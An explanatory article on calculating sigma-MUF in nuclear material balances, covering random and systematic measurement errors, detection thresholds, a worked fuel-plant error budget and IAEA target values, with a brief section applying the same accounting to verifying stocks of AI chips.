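# Sigma-MUF: combining random and systematic measurement errors in nuclear material balances, and an error budget for AI chip balances

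## Material balances and the two kinds of measurement error

Nuclear plants keep material balances because plutonium and enriched uranium are valuable, dangerous and usable in weapons. To draw up a balance, a plant takes its stock at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with its stock at the end. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF), called the inventory difference in the United States. A plant will have some MUF even when no material has been lost or stolen, because its instruments are imperfect. Sigma-MUF is the standard deviation of the MUF that measurement errors alone would produce. It determines how much material could go missing before anyone could distinguish the loss from measurement error. The same arithmetic applies to any stock that people measure or estimate with error, including AI chips.

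### The balance equation

The equation has four terms:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. The agency's 2022 safeguards glossary calls the first three terms together the book inventory, which is the amount that ought to be there. The closing stock is the physical inventory, the amount that staff find. Each balance covers a defined space, called the material balance area, and runs from one stocktaking to the next. Receipts include anything produced inside the area as well as deliveries, and removals include measured waste and radioactive decay.

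Suppose a workshop that makes plutonium fuel opens the year with 60.0 kg of plutonium. It receives 240.0 kg, ships 235.0 kg as finished fuel and discards 1.5 kg as measured waste. The book inventory is then 63.5 kg. At the end of the year the staff stop work, measure everything in the building and find 61.9 kg, so that

MUF = 60.0 + 240.0 − 236.5 − 61.9 = 1.6 kg

A positive MUF is an apparent loss, and a negative MUF is an apparent gain. The stock cannot physically grow on its own, so an apparent gain means the figure contains errors.

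A MUF of 1.6 kg is more surprising for some forms of material than for others. If the material is in discrete items that nobody opens, staff only need to count the items and confirm that they are intact. The IAEA expects a MUF of exactly zero in areas that hold only such items, and treats any other value as a sign of a problem such as an accounting mistake. In plants that handle powders, solutions or gases in bulk, a non-zero MUF is normal.

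### Why balances rarely close

If the four quantities were known exactly and no material were missing, conservation of mass would make the balance close. Pillay (1989), in *Fundamentals of Materials Accounting for Nuclear Safeguards*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory training manual, explains why it does not. Every measured term carries some error. Some terms, such as waste streams, are hard to measure at all, and material also settles in pipes, ducts and glove boxes where instruments can't reach it. If crews clean this equipment at irregular intervals, the plant shows a series of small losses and then a sudden gain, even though no material has left the plant. The IAEA's statistical manual (1982) adds theft and mistakes in recording and reporting data to these causes.

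Only measurement error enters sigma-MUF. In the IAEA manual, the first step of an evaluation is to check whether measurement error alone could have produced the observed MUF. Any MUF it cannot explain goes to a further inquiry, which may be largely non-statistical. This division makes sense because technicians can learn how a scale's errors vary by weighing a reference standard fifty times, but they have no comparable way to learn how often a clerk will write 53 for 35. The remedy for a clerk's mistake is to find the entry and correct it. Including an allowance for such mistakes in sigma-MUF would also widen the range within which a real theft goes unnoticed.

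For residues, Pillay's manual recommends regular cleanouts and measuring what comes out, so that the plant can model the hidden material and include the model's uncertainty in the total. The residue then becomes an estimated term in the balance with its own error. Sigma-MUF leaves out anything that has not been measured or modelled, so the real scatter of a plant's balances will be wider than the calculated scatter.

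### Random and systematic error

An error here is the measured value minus the true value. Croft and Burr (2021), in *Essential Statistical Concepts*, divide it into a random and a systematic part. The random error is one reading minus the average of all the readings that would result from repeating the measurement endlessly under the same conditions. The systematic error is that average minus the true value. Each measurement has a new random error, but the systematic error stays the same for every measurement made under one calibration, so repeating the measurement does not reveal it.

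Working out what the two kinds do to a total takes a few standard terms. The variance of a quantity is the average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The relative standard deviation is the standard deviation divided by the quantity itself, usually given in per cent. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means: it is positive if they tend to err in the same direction, and zero if they are independent. For a sum and a difference,

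Var(A + B) = Var(A) + Var(B) + 2 Cov(A, B)

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Suppose one scale weighs 100 containers, each holding 10 kg of uranium. Each weighing has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 kg, or 1%. The scale's calibration is also off by an unknown amount, with a standard deviation of 0.1 kg per container. For a single container, the two errors contribute equally to the uncertainty.

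The two kinds of error have different effects on the total of 1,000 kg. The random errors are independent, so their covariances are zero and only the 100 variances add up. Their sum is 100 × 0.01 = 1 kg², which gives a standard deviation of 1 kg. Some readings are high and others low, so most of the error cancels. A calibration error is the same for every container, so if the scale reads 0.1 kg heavy, the total is 10 kg too high. The variance of the total then also includes 9,900 covariances of 0.01 kg², one for each ordered pair of containers, which bring it to 100 kg² and the standard deviation to 10 kg. The random error in the total therefore grows with the square root of the number of containers, while the systematic error grows in proportion to the number.

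| Containers | True total | Random error (standard deviation) | Systematic error (standard deviation) | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 kg | 0.1 kg (1%) | 0.1 kg (1%) | 0.14 kg |
| 25 | 250 kg | 0.5 kg (0.2%) | 2.5 kg (1%) | 2.55 kg |
| 100 | 1,000 kg | 1 kg (0.1%) | 10 kg (1%) | 10.05 kg |
| 10,000 | 100,000 kg | 10 kg (0.01%) | 1,000 kg (1%) | 1,000.05 kg |

Extra measurements therefore soon bring little improvement. Weighing each of the 100 containers four times halves the random error but reduces the combined error only from 10.05 kg to 10.01 kg. Halving the systematic error instead, through better calibration, reduces the combined error to 5.1 kg. The IAEA manual accordingly describes systematic error as the dominant concern in many safeguards applications and as the limit on what accounting can achieve.

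One combined uncertainty per instrument is therefore not enough. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, note that the standard international guide to measurement uncertainty does not try to estimate the two variances separately, although both are needed to calculate the uncertainty of a sum. An instrument with a stated uncertainty of 1.4% could leave the total for 100 containers uncertain by 0.14% if its error is all random, or by 1.4% if it is all systematic.

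Whether an error counts as random or systematic depends on the set of measurements in question. Suppose the staff weigh 50 of the containers on one scale and 50 on another, each scale with its own independent 1% calibration error. Each half is then uncertain by 5 kg, and the whole by about 7.1 kg, because the two errors can partly cancel. The IAEA manual uses the term "short-term systematic error" for an error shared by some but not all of the data. Croft and Burr point out that a random uncertainty in the value of a calibration standard becomes systematic for everyone who later relies on that calibration.

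Systematic errors can also partly cancel, because a balance subtracts some measurements from others. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, part of the documentation for an accounting program, includes a negative covariance term for opening and closing stocks measured at the same place without recalibration in between. Suppose the 100 containers are the opening stock, 90 of them remain at the close, and the same scale weighs them both times. The calibration errors are 10 kg and 9 kg in the same direction, so they contribute only 1 kg to the error in the difference. With the random errors included, the measured fall in stock has a standard deviation of 1.7 kg. If a technician recalibrated the scale between the two stocktakings, introducing a new, independent error of the same size, the standard deviation would be 13.5 kg. A full sigma-MUF calculation applies the same method to every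 group of items in all four terms.

### From sigma-MUF to an alarm

To test a balance once sigma-MUF is known, the accountant usually assumes that, with nothing missing, MUF follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation sigma-MUF. The accountant then picks a threshold and investigates any MUF above it. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so a threshold of 1.645 sigma-MUF gives false alarms in 5% of balances with nothing missing.

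A real loss shifts the whole distribution upward by the amount lost. If the loss equals the threshold, the MUF is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it, so the chance of detection is 50%. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss must be 3.29 sigma, which puts the centre of the distribution 1.645 sigma above the threshold. The test detects a loss of one sigma about 26% of the time and a loss of two sigma about 64% of the time.

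If sigma-MUF for the plutonium workshop is 1.2 kg, the alarm threshold is 1.97 kg, and the MUF of 1.6 kg does not reach it. If nothing were missing, measurement error alone would produce a MUF at least that large about one year in eleven. But material could still be missing, because the balance can reliably detect only losses of about 3.9 kg or more, and it would miss a removal of 1.2 kg roughly three times in four. The IAEA calls it diversion into MUF when a diverter leaves the records truthful and counts on sigma-MUF being large enough to hide the removal.

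The 5% false alarm probability is a choice. The IAEA generally sets it lower, with 1% as an example, because each alarm starts an investigation. At 1%, the threshold rises to 2.33 sigma, and the loss that the test detects 95% of the time rises to 3.97 sigma. For a given sigma-MUF, lowering the false alarm probability always raises the probability of missing a loss, and only better measurement can reduce both.

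All of this assumes that the calculated sigma-MUF is exactly right, which the IAEA manual considers highly unlikely. The error figures that go into it are estimates, the formulas are approximate, and analysts sometimes treat a conversion factor as if it had no error. If the true sigma-MUF is 1.5 times the calculated one, a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate gives about 14%.

The acceptable size of sigma-MUF depends on how much material matters. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the manufacture of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of the fissile isotope uranium-235 in high enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below that level, which corresponds to 10 tonnes of natural uranium. These amounts allow for unavoidable losses in processing and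 are not critical masses. Dividing them by 3.29 gives the largest sigma-MUF at which a balance would still detect the loss of one significant quantity 95% of the time: 2.4 kg for plutonium, 7.6 kg of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium, and 22.8 kg of uranium-235 in low enriched uranium. The workshop meets this standard. The 100 containers would also meet it easily if they held reactor-grade uranium at 4% enrichment, because an error of 10 kg in the uranium is an error of only 0.4 kg in the uranium-235.

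### Chips as a stock to balance

Governments that agreed to limit the training of advanced AI systems would need some assurance that no party was training one on undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking the chips and their supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Covert sites may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, whereas the chip supply chain is narrow and can be monitored. They would locate the chips at an initial date, by declaration and inspection or by monitoring the factories, and keep them under watch from then on. In accounting terms, this gives an opening stock and recorded movements, and a later count would complete the chip balance. A treaty's threshold would take the place of the significant quantity.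 The balance can count units, but chip models differ widely in computing power, so a common measure is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the computing capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A chip with twice that capacity counts as 2 H100e. Because chips are discrete items, a balance built on complete counts should close at zero. The public figures, however, come mainly from production estimates and company statements, in which one wrong assumption about an average price or a conversion factor biases the figures for thousands of chips in the same direction, as a badly calibrated scale does for every container it weighs.

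## A uranium fuel plant: calculating sigma-MUF step by step

A plant that makes fuel for power reactors receives uranium hexafluoride (UF6) in steel cylinders. It converts the UF6 to uranium oxide, presses the oxide into pellets and ships them. Hundreds of tonnes pass through each year while the stock on hand stays much smaller, so sigma-MUF depends mainly on the errors in two large totals, receipts and shipments. It also depends heavily on whether the two totals share errors, as they would if the plant used the same scale and laboratory for both.

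Suppose an invented plant receives 200 cylinders in a year, each holding 1,500 kg of uranium, which makes 300,000 kg in all. It ships 298,000 kg in 1,490 boxes of pellets, with 200 kg of uranium in each box. It starts the year with 20,000 kg in stock and ends with 21,900 kg, so that

MUF = 20,000 + 300,000 − 298,000 − 21,900 = 100 kg

Whether 100 kg is a lot depends on sigma-MUF. The calculation makes sense only if the plant measured each term separately. The IAEA manual warns against calculating a waste stream as the difference between what entered a process and what left it, because the balance then closes automatically and the MUF is meaningless.

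### The error model

The usual starting point is a multiplicative error model, in which errors grow in proportion to the mass:

measured mass = true mass × (1 + s + r)

Here s is the relative systematic error and r is the relative random error. Both have mean zero, and their standard deviations are δs and δr. Sandia National Laboratories' *Error model* adopts this form because the IAEA uses it widely.

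A uranium mass is the product of two measured quantities, the net weight of the material and the fraction of it that is uranium. To find the fraction, staff take a small sample and a laboratory analyses it. In gravimetry, a common method, a chemist heats the sample until it becomes an oxide of known composition and then weighs it. The measured mass therefore contains a weighing error, a sampling error and an assay error:

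measured mass = true mass × (1 + weighing error) × (1 + sampling error + assay error)

Multiplying this out gives the sum of the three errors plus some products of errors. If each error is about 0.05%, a product of two is about 0.00003%, which the accountant can ignore. The relative errors then add, and if they are independent, their variances add too. According to the IAEA manual, this approximation is adequate for relative errors below about 5% to 10%.

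The example's error figures come from the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022), which lists the measurement uncertainties that a typical plant laboratory or inspection should be able to achieve. A load cell is the sensor in an industrial scale.

| Step | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing a cylinder on load cells | 0.05% | 0.05% |
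| Sampling the UF6 | 0.05% | no value yet; taken as zero |
| Gravimetry | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Combined | 0.087% | 0.071% |

Each combined figure is the square root of the sum of the squares of the figures above it. Setting the missing systematic sampling error to zero is a favourable assumption, because using the IAEA's target value for pellets, 0.05%, would raise the combined systematic error to 0.087%.

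### From single items to the whole balance

To get from one item to the balance, give each item a sign: plus for opening stock and receipts, minus for removals and closing stock. Let x be an item's true mass, and suppose for now that a single systematic error s applies to everything. The measured MUF is then

MUF = Σ ±x (1 + s + r) = Σ ±x + s × (Σ ±x) + Σ ±x r

The first sum on the right is the true MUF, which has no error. In the second term, s multiplies the signed total of all the masses. The last sum contains a separate, independent r for each item. The variance is therefore

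Var(MUF) = δs² × (Σ ±x)² + δr² × Σ x²

The accountant squares each item's random error contribution before adding, so every item increases the variance, but adds the signed masses before squaring for systematic errors, so masses with opposite signs offset each other. A real plant has several systematic errors, one for each scale and each laboratory method. For each one, the accountant adds the signed masses of the items it affects, squares the total, and multiplies by that error's δs², then adds up the results for all the errors.

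For the receipts, the random error of one cylinder is 0.087% of 1,500 kg, or 1.3 kg. Over 200 cylinders it grows by a factor of √200, to 18 kg. The systematic error is 0.071% of the whole 300,000 kg, or 212 kg.

The random error of the shipments depends on how the plant takes its samples. If it weighs every box but sends the laboratory only one pellet sample from each batch of ten boxes, all ten share one sampling error and one assay error. The IAEA manual therefore divides each random variance by the number of times the step is performed: 1,490 weighings, 149 samples and 149 analyses. With a random error of 0.05% for each step, weighing contributes 3.9 kg, and sampling and analysis contribute 12.2 kg each. Combined in quadrature, these give 17.7 kg. Sampling every box would reduce the figure to 6.7 kg, but it would require ten times as many analyses and barely change the overall sigma-MUF,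 because the systematic errors are much larger.

Some plants skip the analysis and multiply every weight by a standard factor. This removes the random sampling and assay errors, but any error in the factor is systematic. In one of the manual's examples, a plant making fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides has a sigma-MUF of 3.3 kg of plutonium. The plant then stops assaying its incoming plutonium oxide and assumes it is 87.5% plutonium, a figure known to be slightly high, with a systematic uncertainty of 0.25%. Sigma-MUF rises to about 4.8 kg. Choosing a better factor from past data, with an uncertainty of 0.12%, brings sigma-MUF back close to 3.3 kg.

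### When errors cancel between receipts and shipments

For comparison, give the shipments the same systematic errors as the receipts, 0.05% for weighing and 0.05% for assay. (The target value for pellet sampling would add another 0.05%, raising the shipments' systematic error from 211 kg to 258 kg.)

If the plant uses different scales and laboratories for the two flows, their errors are independent. The receipts contribute 212 kg and the shipments 211 kg, so the combined systematic error is √(212² + 211²), or 299 kg.

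If instead the same systematic errors apply to both flows, the accountant subtracts shipments from receipts before squaring. The difference is 300,000 − 298,000 = 2,000 kg, and 0.071% of that is 1.4 kg. For example, a scale that reads 0.05% heavy overstates the receipts by 150 kg and the shipments by 149 kg, which puts the balance off by only 1 kg. The random errors do not cancel this way, and they leave a sigma-MUF of about 25 kg for the two flows together.

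A MUF of 100 kg is therefore a third of one sigma if the errors are independent and nearly four sigma if they are fully shared. An accountant who wrongly assumed shared errors would get frequent false alarms. Assuming independence when the errors are in fact shared would raise the 5% alarm threshold from about 42 kg to about 490 kg, so the accountant could miss a large loss.

Full sharing is unlikely in this plant. The IAEA's target value for load cells assumes that the load lies between 50% and 100% of the scale's range, so a scale suited to a full cylinder would be a poor choice for a 200 kg box. A shared laboratory is more plausible. If the assay error is common to both flows and the weighing errors are independent, the systematic error is 211 kg. This figure assumes that the laboratory's method has the same percentage error for UF6 as for pellets, which the plant would need to check.

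### Recalibration

If the plant recalibrates its receiving scale and its assay method every month, and each calibration has a new, independent error, then each error applies to 25,000 kg of receipts instead of 300,000 kg. The twelve errors partly cancel, and the systematic error of the receipts falls from 212 kg to 212/√12, or 61 kg.

That result holds only if the calibrations are independent. If technicians use the same reference weights and chemical standards all year, errors in those standards carry over from month to month. If these shared errors account for a quarter of the systematic variance, monthly recalibration reduces the receipts' error only to 119 kg.

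The IAEA manual shows how random and systematic errors combine, using the example of 19 UF6 cylinders weighed over four days. The scale's errors have standard deviations of 0.6 lb for a lasting error, 1.2 lb for an error that changes daily and 1.6 lb for a random error in each weighing. The lasting error is the same for all 19 cylinders, so its variance is multiplied by 19², or 361. Cylinders weighed on the same day share a daily error. The daily groups contain 4, 3, 7 and 5 cylinders, so the daily variance is multiplied by 4² + 3² + 7² + 5² = 99. The random errors are independent, so their variance is multiplied by 19. The total weight then has a standard deviation of 17.9 lb. Treating every error as random would give 9.1 lb, and weighing all the cylinders on one day would give 26.4 lb.

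Recalibration can also increase the systematic error in a balance. If receipts and shipments share a calibration, their errors cancel only for the amounts measured under that calibration. Suppose all the cylinders arrive before a mid-year recalibration and all the boxes leave after it. The signed totals are then +300,000 kg under the first calibration and −298,000 kg under the second, and the systematic error returns to 299 kg. If uranium arrives and leaves steadily, each month's receipts and shipments nearly offset each other, so their systematic errors still largely cancel. The receipts and shipments need not be the same uranium, because the calculation depends only on the masses measured under each calibration.

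The table gives the error from receipts and shipments alone.

| Arrangement | Systematic error | Systematic and random combined |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scales and laboratories | 299 kg | 300 kg |
| Separate scales, one laboratory | 211 kg | 213 kg |
| One scale and one laboratory | 1.4 kg | 25 kg |
| Separate scales and laboratories, independent monthly calibrations | 86 kg | 90 kg |

### Opening and closing stock

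The opening stock of 20,000 kg consists of 6,000 kg in four sealed cylinders and 14,000 kg of clean scrap in 140 drums. At the end of the year, the stock consists of the same four cylinders, still unopened, and 15,900 kg of scrap in 159 drums.

The four cylinders have no effect on sigma-MUF. The plant measured them once, before the year began, and carries the same figure in both stocks, so any error in that figure, random or systematic, is added once and subtracted once. The IAEA manual therefore tells the accountant to delete such items before the calculation. The same applies to a cylinder that arrives during the year and is still sealed at the end, if the plant carries it at its receipt value.

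If staff reweigh and reanalyse the four cylinders at the end of the year to check the old figure, but keep that figure in the books, sigma-MUF does not change. If they book the new figure, the random errors no longer cancel and the balance gains an error of 3.7 kg for no benefit. But an item that drops out of sigma-MUF also drops out of the MUF. If someone had emptied one of the cylinders and the plant carried the old figure forward, the loss would not appear in the MUF, so the plant must rely on seals and inspections for those items.

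The scrap does count, because the plant has processed some drums and filled others. We assume the plant weighs, samples and analyses every drum. The target value for the random error in sampling clean scrap is 1%, twenty times the value for UF6, because scrap varies from place to place within a container. With the same weighing and assay errors as before, each 100 kg drum has a random error of about 1 kg. The 299 drums in the two stocks together contribute 17 kg, almost as much as the 200 cylinders of receipts, although the drums hold only a tenth as much uranium. If the scrap were dirty, the target value would be 10% and the contribution would be 173 kg.

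If the plant doesn't recalibrate between the stocktakings, the systematic errors apply only to the change in scrap, 14,000 − 15,900 = −1,900 kg, and 0.071% of that is 1.3 kg. Bonner and colleagues' formula gives the same result because it multiplies the systematic variance by the square of the change in inventory. If the plant calibrated independently at each stocktaking, the contribution would rise to 15 kg.

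If one systematic error applied to every measurement in the plant, the signed total would cover all four terms of the balance and equal the MUF. The error in the MUF would then be 0.071% of 100 kg, or 0.07 kg. An error that scales every measurement by the same percentage barely changes the MUF, so a balance that closes well does not prove that the plant's measurements are right.

### Errors fixed in kilograms

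The model so far assumes that errors are proportional to mass. According to the IAEA manual, the most notable exception is scales, whose errors are more likely to be a fixed number of kilograms whatever the load. For scales like this, the accountant counts weighings instead of kilograms. If a is the standard deviation of the fixed error, the random variance is a² times the number of weighings. The systematic variance is a² times the square of the net number of weighings, with plus and minus assigned as before.

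The two formulas agree for a single group of identical items. A systematic error of 0.75 kg per cylinder adds up to 150 kg over 200 cylinders, the same as a 0.05% error. The formulas disagree when one scale weighs items of different sizes. If the plant also used that scale for its 1,490 boxes, the signed number of weighings would be 200 − 1,490 = −1,290, and the error would be 1,290 × 0.75 kg, or about 968 kg. The percentage formula gives 1 kg for the same shared scale because it assumes that the error is proportional to the load. Weighing each container full and empty on the same scale would remove the problem, because subtracting the empty weight from the full weight cancels a fixed error.

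### From uranium to uranium-235

Safeguards on enriched uranium also depend on the mass of uranium-235, which is the uranium mass multiplied by the enrichment (the fraction of the uranium that is uranium-235). The enrichment measurement therefore adds one more relative error.

Suppose all the uranium in the plant is 4% enriched. The receipts then contain 12,000 kg of uranium-235 and the shipments 11,920 kg. If the plant knew the enrichment exactly, the independent weighing and assay errors would give a systematic error of 4% of 299 kg, or 12 kg. But the plant measures enrichment with a mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by mass, and this measurement adds its own error. The target value for its systematic error is 0.05% for low enriched UF6 in one common type of instrument, and 0.1% for pellets in the types used for solid samples. If the plant records separate enrichment results for receipts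 and shipments, the total systematic error rises to 18 kg.

The plant can avoid this increase by keeping batches of different enrichment apart. Turning UF6 into pellets does not change the enrichment, so the plant can record the enrichment measured on receipt for the product as well, and measure the pellets only to confirm it. The enrichment error is then common to both flows and almost cancels out, leaving 12 kg.

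The IAEA manual finds a similar effect in a fuel plant that takes in 240,000 kg of uranium at three enrichments. With the same instruments and the same uranium, sigma-MUF for uranium-235 is 6.0 kg when the plant uses its product measurements only as checks, and 11.0 kg when it enters them in its accounts.

For plants that do not change the enrichment, the manual recommends focusing on the total uranium balance. If that balance is under control, the uranium-235 balance can go wrong only through mistakes in recording enrichment values. Plants still have to measure enrichment, because otherwise someone could swap enriched uranium for the same weight of less enriched uranium without changing the total uranium balance.

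### Which measurement to improve

This table lists every contribution to sigma-MUF for total uranium, assuming the plant uses separate scales and laboratories for receipts and shipments and does not recalibrate during the year.

| Source of error | Signed mass affected | Contribution | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts, weighing (systematic) | +300,000 kg | 150 kg | 24.9% |
| Receipts, assay (systematic) | +300,000 kg | 150 kg | 24.9% |
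| Shipments, weighing (systematic) | −298,000 kg | 149 kg | 24.6% |
| Shipments, assay (systematic) | −298,000 kg | 149 kg | 24.6% |
| Scrap, weighing and assay (systematic) | −1,900 kg | 1.3 kg | below 0.01% |
| Receipts (random) | item by item | 18 kg | 0.4% |
| Shipments (random) | item by item | 18 kg | 0.3% |
| Scrap (random) | item by item | 17 kg | 0.3% |
| Sigma-MUF | | 301 kg | 100% |

The contributions combine as squares, so their shares of the variance are a better guide to which errors matter most. Croft and Burr call such a list an uncertainty budget and observe that a few large terms usually dominate it. Here the random errors together make up about 1% of the variance. Halving the sampling error for scrap, perhaps by taking several samples from every drum, would reduce sigma-MUF by less than half a kilogram. Halving any one of the four large systematic errors would reduce it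 to 271 kg. Sending both flows to one laboratory would reduce it to 214 kg if the assay error is common to both. Independent monthly calibrations of the scales and assay methods for both flows would reduce it to 92 kg.

A small flow can contribute more to sigma-MUF than a much larger one. In the manual's plant with 240,000 kg of input, sigma-MUF for total uranium is 212 kg. The largest contributions are the systematic errors in assaying the incoming powder, at 137 kg, and in weighing it, at 105 kg. But the solid waste, at 1,200 kg only 0.5% of the input, contributes 55 kg, because staff measure it from outside the container with a systematic error of 4.6%. The scale that weighs 238,800 kg of product contributes 42 kg. Nearly all the random variance comes from dirty scrap and from sludge left by grinding the pellets. The manual notes that such an analysis may also show where a plant is measuring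 more than it needs to and can move the effort elsewhere.

Accountants can use software to test changes to a plant's accounting system before paying for new equipment. *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024) describes a free program from Sandia National Laboratories that does this, and Sandia's *Exercise 2* applies it to a simulated fuel plant. The user first sets every random and systematic error to 3%, and sigma-MUF settles at about 600 kg. The contribution table shows that the incoming cylinders and the outgoing fuel pins, the metal tubes that hold the pellets, contribute most because they carry the most uranium. The user then reduces the errors for those two flows to 1%, leaving the rest at 3%, and sigma-MUF falls to about 210 kg.

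If the two flows had been the only source of error, cutting their errors to a third would have reduced sigma-MUF to 200 kg. The other measurements therefore contributed very little at first, and the two flows still account for most of the variance after the change.

In this exercise the random and systematic contributions are equal, but they would not be at the plant with 200 cylinders. The formula in Sandia National Laboratories' documentation applies the random error once to the total at each measurement point, as if the plant measured the whole flow in a single step. For the 200 cylinders, this formula would give a random error of 260 kg instead of 18 kg. An accountant who used it for separately measured items would overstate sigma-MUF and might pay for repeat measurements the plant does not need.

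## The International Target Values: where the error figures come from

Sigma-MUF for the uranium fuel plant came to 301 kg largely because the calculation used 0.05% for each of four systematic errors. If the real errors were 0.1%, sigma-MUF would be about 600 kg. The 0.05% figures come from the IAEA's International Target Values (ITVs). The agency derives most of its first estimates from items that both a plant's operator and an inspector have measured, and outside specialists then revise those estimates.

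### What a target value is

An ITV gives two relative standard deviations, one for random and one for systematic error. Both apply to a single determination, meaning one laboratory analysis of one sample or one instrument reading on one item. The IAEA sets them for a typical plant laboratory under normal working conditions, so a specialist laboratory under ideal conditions should have smaller errors.

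The IAEA describes the ITVs as a "motivating goal", not as regulation. The standard safeguards agreement requires a state's measurement system to meet the latest international standards or be equivalent in quality, and the ITVs give inspectors a common reference for judging that. But Mayer, Aregbe and colleagues (2009) describe target values both as something for laboratories to strive for and as a reasonable minimum requirement for safeguards authorities to use. *Applicability of International and DOE Target Values to ALD Destructive Measurement Applications* (2002), from the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear complex, is more lenient. It says a method can be acceptable for some materials and purposes even if its uncertainties exceed the target values.

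### From a European list to a continuous review

In the 1970s the IAEA set an expected uncertainty for the whole material balance of each type of plant. Those figures could not show whether a particular scale or laboratory method was performing well. In 1979 a working group of the European Safeguards Research and Development Association (ESARDA) presented a list of target values for destructive analysis, in which a laboratory uses up a small sample of the material. The group revised the list in 1983 after consulting plant laboratories. In 1987 the group and the US-based Institute of Nuclear Materials Management jointly published values for random and systematic errors, and the 1988 edition added random sampling errors.

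The IAEA convened its own consultants in 1991 and published the first international edition in 1993. That edition added weighing, volume measurement and non-destructive assay, in which an instrument measures the radiation from an intact item, to the European list. New editions followed for 2000 and 2010, the second as technical report STR-368. Revision 1.1 of that report, dated September 2022, appears to be the latest full edition.

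Preparing the 2022 revision took about three years. Groups of specialists, each covering a family of methods, reviewed the IAEA's first estimates, removed obsolete entries and proposed new ones. They had to state the basis for each value, which could be experimental data, a calculation or expert judgement. Participants in an online consultants' meeting in May and June 2021 discussed the results and proposed replacing the ten-year cycle with a continuous review. Krzysztoszek, Berlizov and colleagues (2024) report in *INTERNATIONAL TARGET VALUES* that the IAEA has since adopted this system, supported by a network of more than 100 experts. The agency can now add or change values as needed, so an accountant should check for updates to individual tables as well as for a new edition.

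### A thousandfold range

The random errors in the 2022 tables range from 0.01% for a good scale to 10% or more for mixed or heavily shielded material.

| Measurement | Random error | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing an item of 6 to 15 tonnes on a gyroscopic scale | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Volume of liquid in a modern, carefully calibrated accounting tank | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| Volume of liquid in an older accounting tank | 0.3% | 0.2% |
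| Plutonium in a can of oxide, by counting neutrons | 1% | 0.5% |
| Plutonium in a waste drum, by counting neutrons | 10% | 5% |
| Enrichment of depleted UF6, by gamma rays through 16 mm of steel | 20% | 5% |
| Sampling dirty uranium scrap | 10% | not yet defined |

The largest errors usually come from the material or its container. For dirty scrap, the recommendation is to take only two 30 g samples, which may not represent the whole drum. Footnotes add further conditions. For example, the errors of a scale hanging from a crane can double outdoors.

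The systematic column has large gaps, like the one filled with zero in the fuel plant's calculation. Only three of the 17 materials in the sampling table have a systematic value for measurements of uranium or plutonium content. The existing figures are also rounder than raw statistical estimates would be. In the table for laboratory measurements of uranium content, 13 of the 14 entries have the same value for random and systematic error. Raw estimates are unlikely to match this often, so the pattern probably reflects rounding and agreement among the experts.

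### Learning the errors from paired data

A laboratory can find its measurement errors by measuring a certified reference material many times under controlled conditions. Inspectors have fewer opportunities to do this, because they visit on a schedule and don't choose the operator's methods. *Statistical error model-based and GUM-based analysis of measurement uncertainties in nuclear safeguards* (Alique, Aregbe and colleagues, 2022) explains that the IAEA needs error estimates independent of the operator's, because a larger declared error would make a larger MUF look harmless.

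The IAEA therefore uses paired data, which are measurements of the same item by two different methods (Martin and Krieger, 2014, *The Analysis of Measurement Errors as Outlined in GUM*). The operator declares a value for each item, often from a laboratory analysis, and the inspector measures some of the same items, often with a portable instrument. The agency's database holds more than 30 years of such pairs. Analysts check the data, remove outliers and apply analysis of variance, which divides the scatter in the data among its sources. The agency uses the resulting variances both to evaluate individual material balances and to produce the ITVs (Walsh, Burr and Martin, *Discussion of the IAEA Error Approach to Producing Variance Estimates*).

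Suppose an inspector visits a plant three times and measures four drums of uranium oxide on each visit. The figures are invented and are in kilograms of uranium.

| Visit | Operator | Inspector | Operator minus inspector | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.4, 100.0, 99.9, 100.1 | 99.5, 99.7, 99.2, 99.6 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 100.2, 100.1, 99.7, 100.0 | 100.9, 100.2, 100.2, 100.3 | −0.7, −0.1, −0.5, −0.3 | −0.4 |
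| 3 | 99.9, 100.4, 100.3, 100.2 | 99.8, 100.0, 100.5, 100.1 | 0.1, 0.4, −0.2, 0.1 | 0.1 |

The true mass of each drum cancels out of the difference, leaving only the two parties' errors. Each party's systematic error is the same for all four drums in a visit, so the scatter of the four differences around their average must come from random error. The squared deviations from the three visits' averages add up to 0.58 kg². The four deviations in each visit must sum to zero, so only three of them are independent, and the analyst divides the total by nine for the three visits. This gives a random variance of 0.064 kg² and a standard deviation of 0.25 kg.

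Systematic errors change between visits, when the parties recalibrate their instruments or the working conditions change, so they make the average difference vary from visit to visit. The three averages have a variance of 0.25 kg². Random error alone would give an average of four differences a variance of 0.064/4, or 0.016 kg². Subtracting this leaves 0.234 kg² for systematic error, a standard deviation of 0.48 kg. Each drum holds about 100 kg, so the combined errors of operator and inspector are roughly 0.25% random and 0.48% systematic.

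Three visits are too few to establish the systematic error with any confidence. The sample standard deviation of the averages is 0.5 kg, but if the averages follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.26 kg to 3.1 kg. Measuring more drums per visit would hardly help, because each visit yields only one new pair of systematic errors. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) uses simulations to show that two visits with two items each are too few to be useful. Three to five visits with ten items each give a better estimate and are typically feasible.

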